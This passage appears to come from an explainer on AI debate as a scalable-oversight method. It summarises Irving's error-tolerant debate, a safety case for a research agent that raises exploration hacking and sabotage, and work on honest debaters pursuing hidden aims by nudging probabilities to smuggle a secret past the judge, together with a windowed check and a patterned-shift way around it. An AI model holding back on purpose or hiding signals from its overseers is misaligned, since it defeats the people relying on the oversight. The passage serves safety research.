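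*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent may replace some of the human judgements an argument depends on with any answers it likes, for up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the debater making the claim can win only if it has an argument that still holds whichever judgements the opponent replaces.

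Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%. The opponent may then overrule up to 100 human answers, so it can defeat any argument that depends on a single answer, even a correct one. An argument with many separate supports may survive. The rule therefore protects people from their own mistakes, but it would also lose true answers that rest on only a few judgements, including any answer about the coin on camera.

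No debater could write down its decision about every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent, as in cross-examination, and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. The trainers would also test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many.

Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find the right value of ε without correct answers to compare with the human ones. Irving replied that more people with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which would reveal some of the errors. Otherwise, trainers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this last method is not great, because it sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

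The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. Irving raises this difficulty and does not claim to have solved it.

### What a safety case would ask of debate

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, also at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent would work in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people a week or two, and then send out a paper. The company would reset the data centre before the next run. Their argument rests on four claims:

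1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. Debaters near an equilibrium give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training while the system is in use keeps that share small.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim requires a guarantee that the debaters are not holding back. A model might avoid trying a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat and human judgements without large systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they expect getting good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts. They do not think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with the techniques of 2025.

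They accept that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, and treat this as a limit on which questions debate can answer. They worry more about a false claim with a compelling argument, such as an argument that uses one word in different senses. Their sketch therefore depends much more on debate avoiding wrong answers than on it answering every question.

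This works because the setting tolerates a few mistakes. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and no more than 0.1% of them are bad, it will take at most about ten bad actions. An attempt to sabotage the research that requires 50 will then almost certainly fail. But when the decision is whether to release a new and much more powerful model, one wrong answer can be enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues say their argument does not cover such high-stakes decisions. The third premise is therefore stronger for decisions that people can't reverse than for routine work that they can check and redo.

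### When every verdict is right

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue reach the argument's conclusion without its second or third premise. The judge in their paper reaches the right verdict and the debater's statements are accurate enough to pass, but the debater still chooses which true things to say.

Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can prove that it is, and can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. The judge doesn't have to decide who was to blame but may still form an opinion about it. If the real cause is a lost fact, that opinion is unfounded even though the verdict is correct. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute's series on debate, had already warned that when many answers are honest, a system can, over time, exploit its freedom to choose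 among them.

Holland and colleagues give the debater two objectives. Φ measures success at the task, such as winning the debate, and Ψ measures some hidden aim. The debater chooses the strategy with the largest average value of

Φ + λΨ,

among those for which the average of Φ is at least γ. Here λ is the weight that the debater puts on the hidden aim, and γ is the lowest acceptable level of success. If many strategies win the debate, the hidden aim decides between them.

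They apply this to doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater states a probability for each uncertain step. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, so a debater can shift every probability slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes or no. In the most favourable case they analyse, a shift of less than 1 in 2,400 barely changes the chance of winning. But the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the secret. For a shift of about 1 in 2,400, this takes on the order of six million steps. A casino can detect a very slightly biased coin after enough tosses for the same reason.

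A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over the last W steps as well as the error in a single step. A window of about 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1 in 2,400, and catching a shift a tenth as large takes a window 100 times as long. With this rule, an accurate debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only shifts that always go in the same direction. A debater that moved some probabilities up and others down in a prearranged pattern could keep the average error close to zero.
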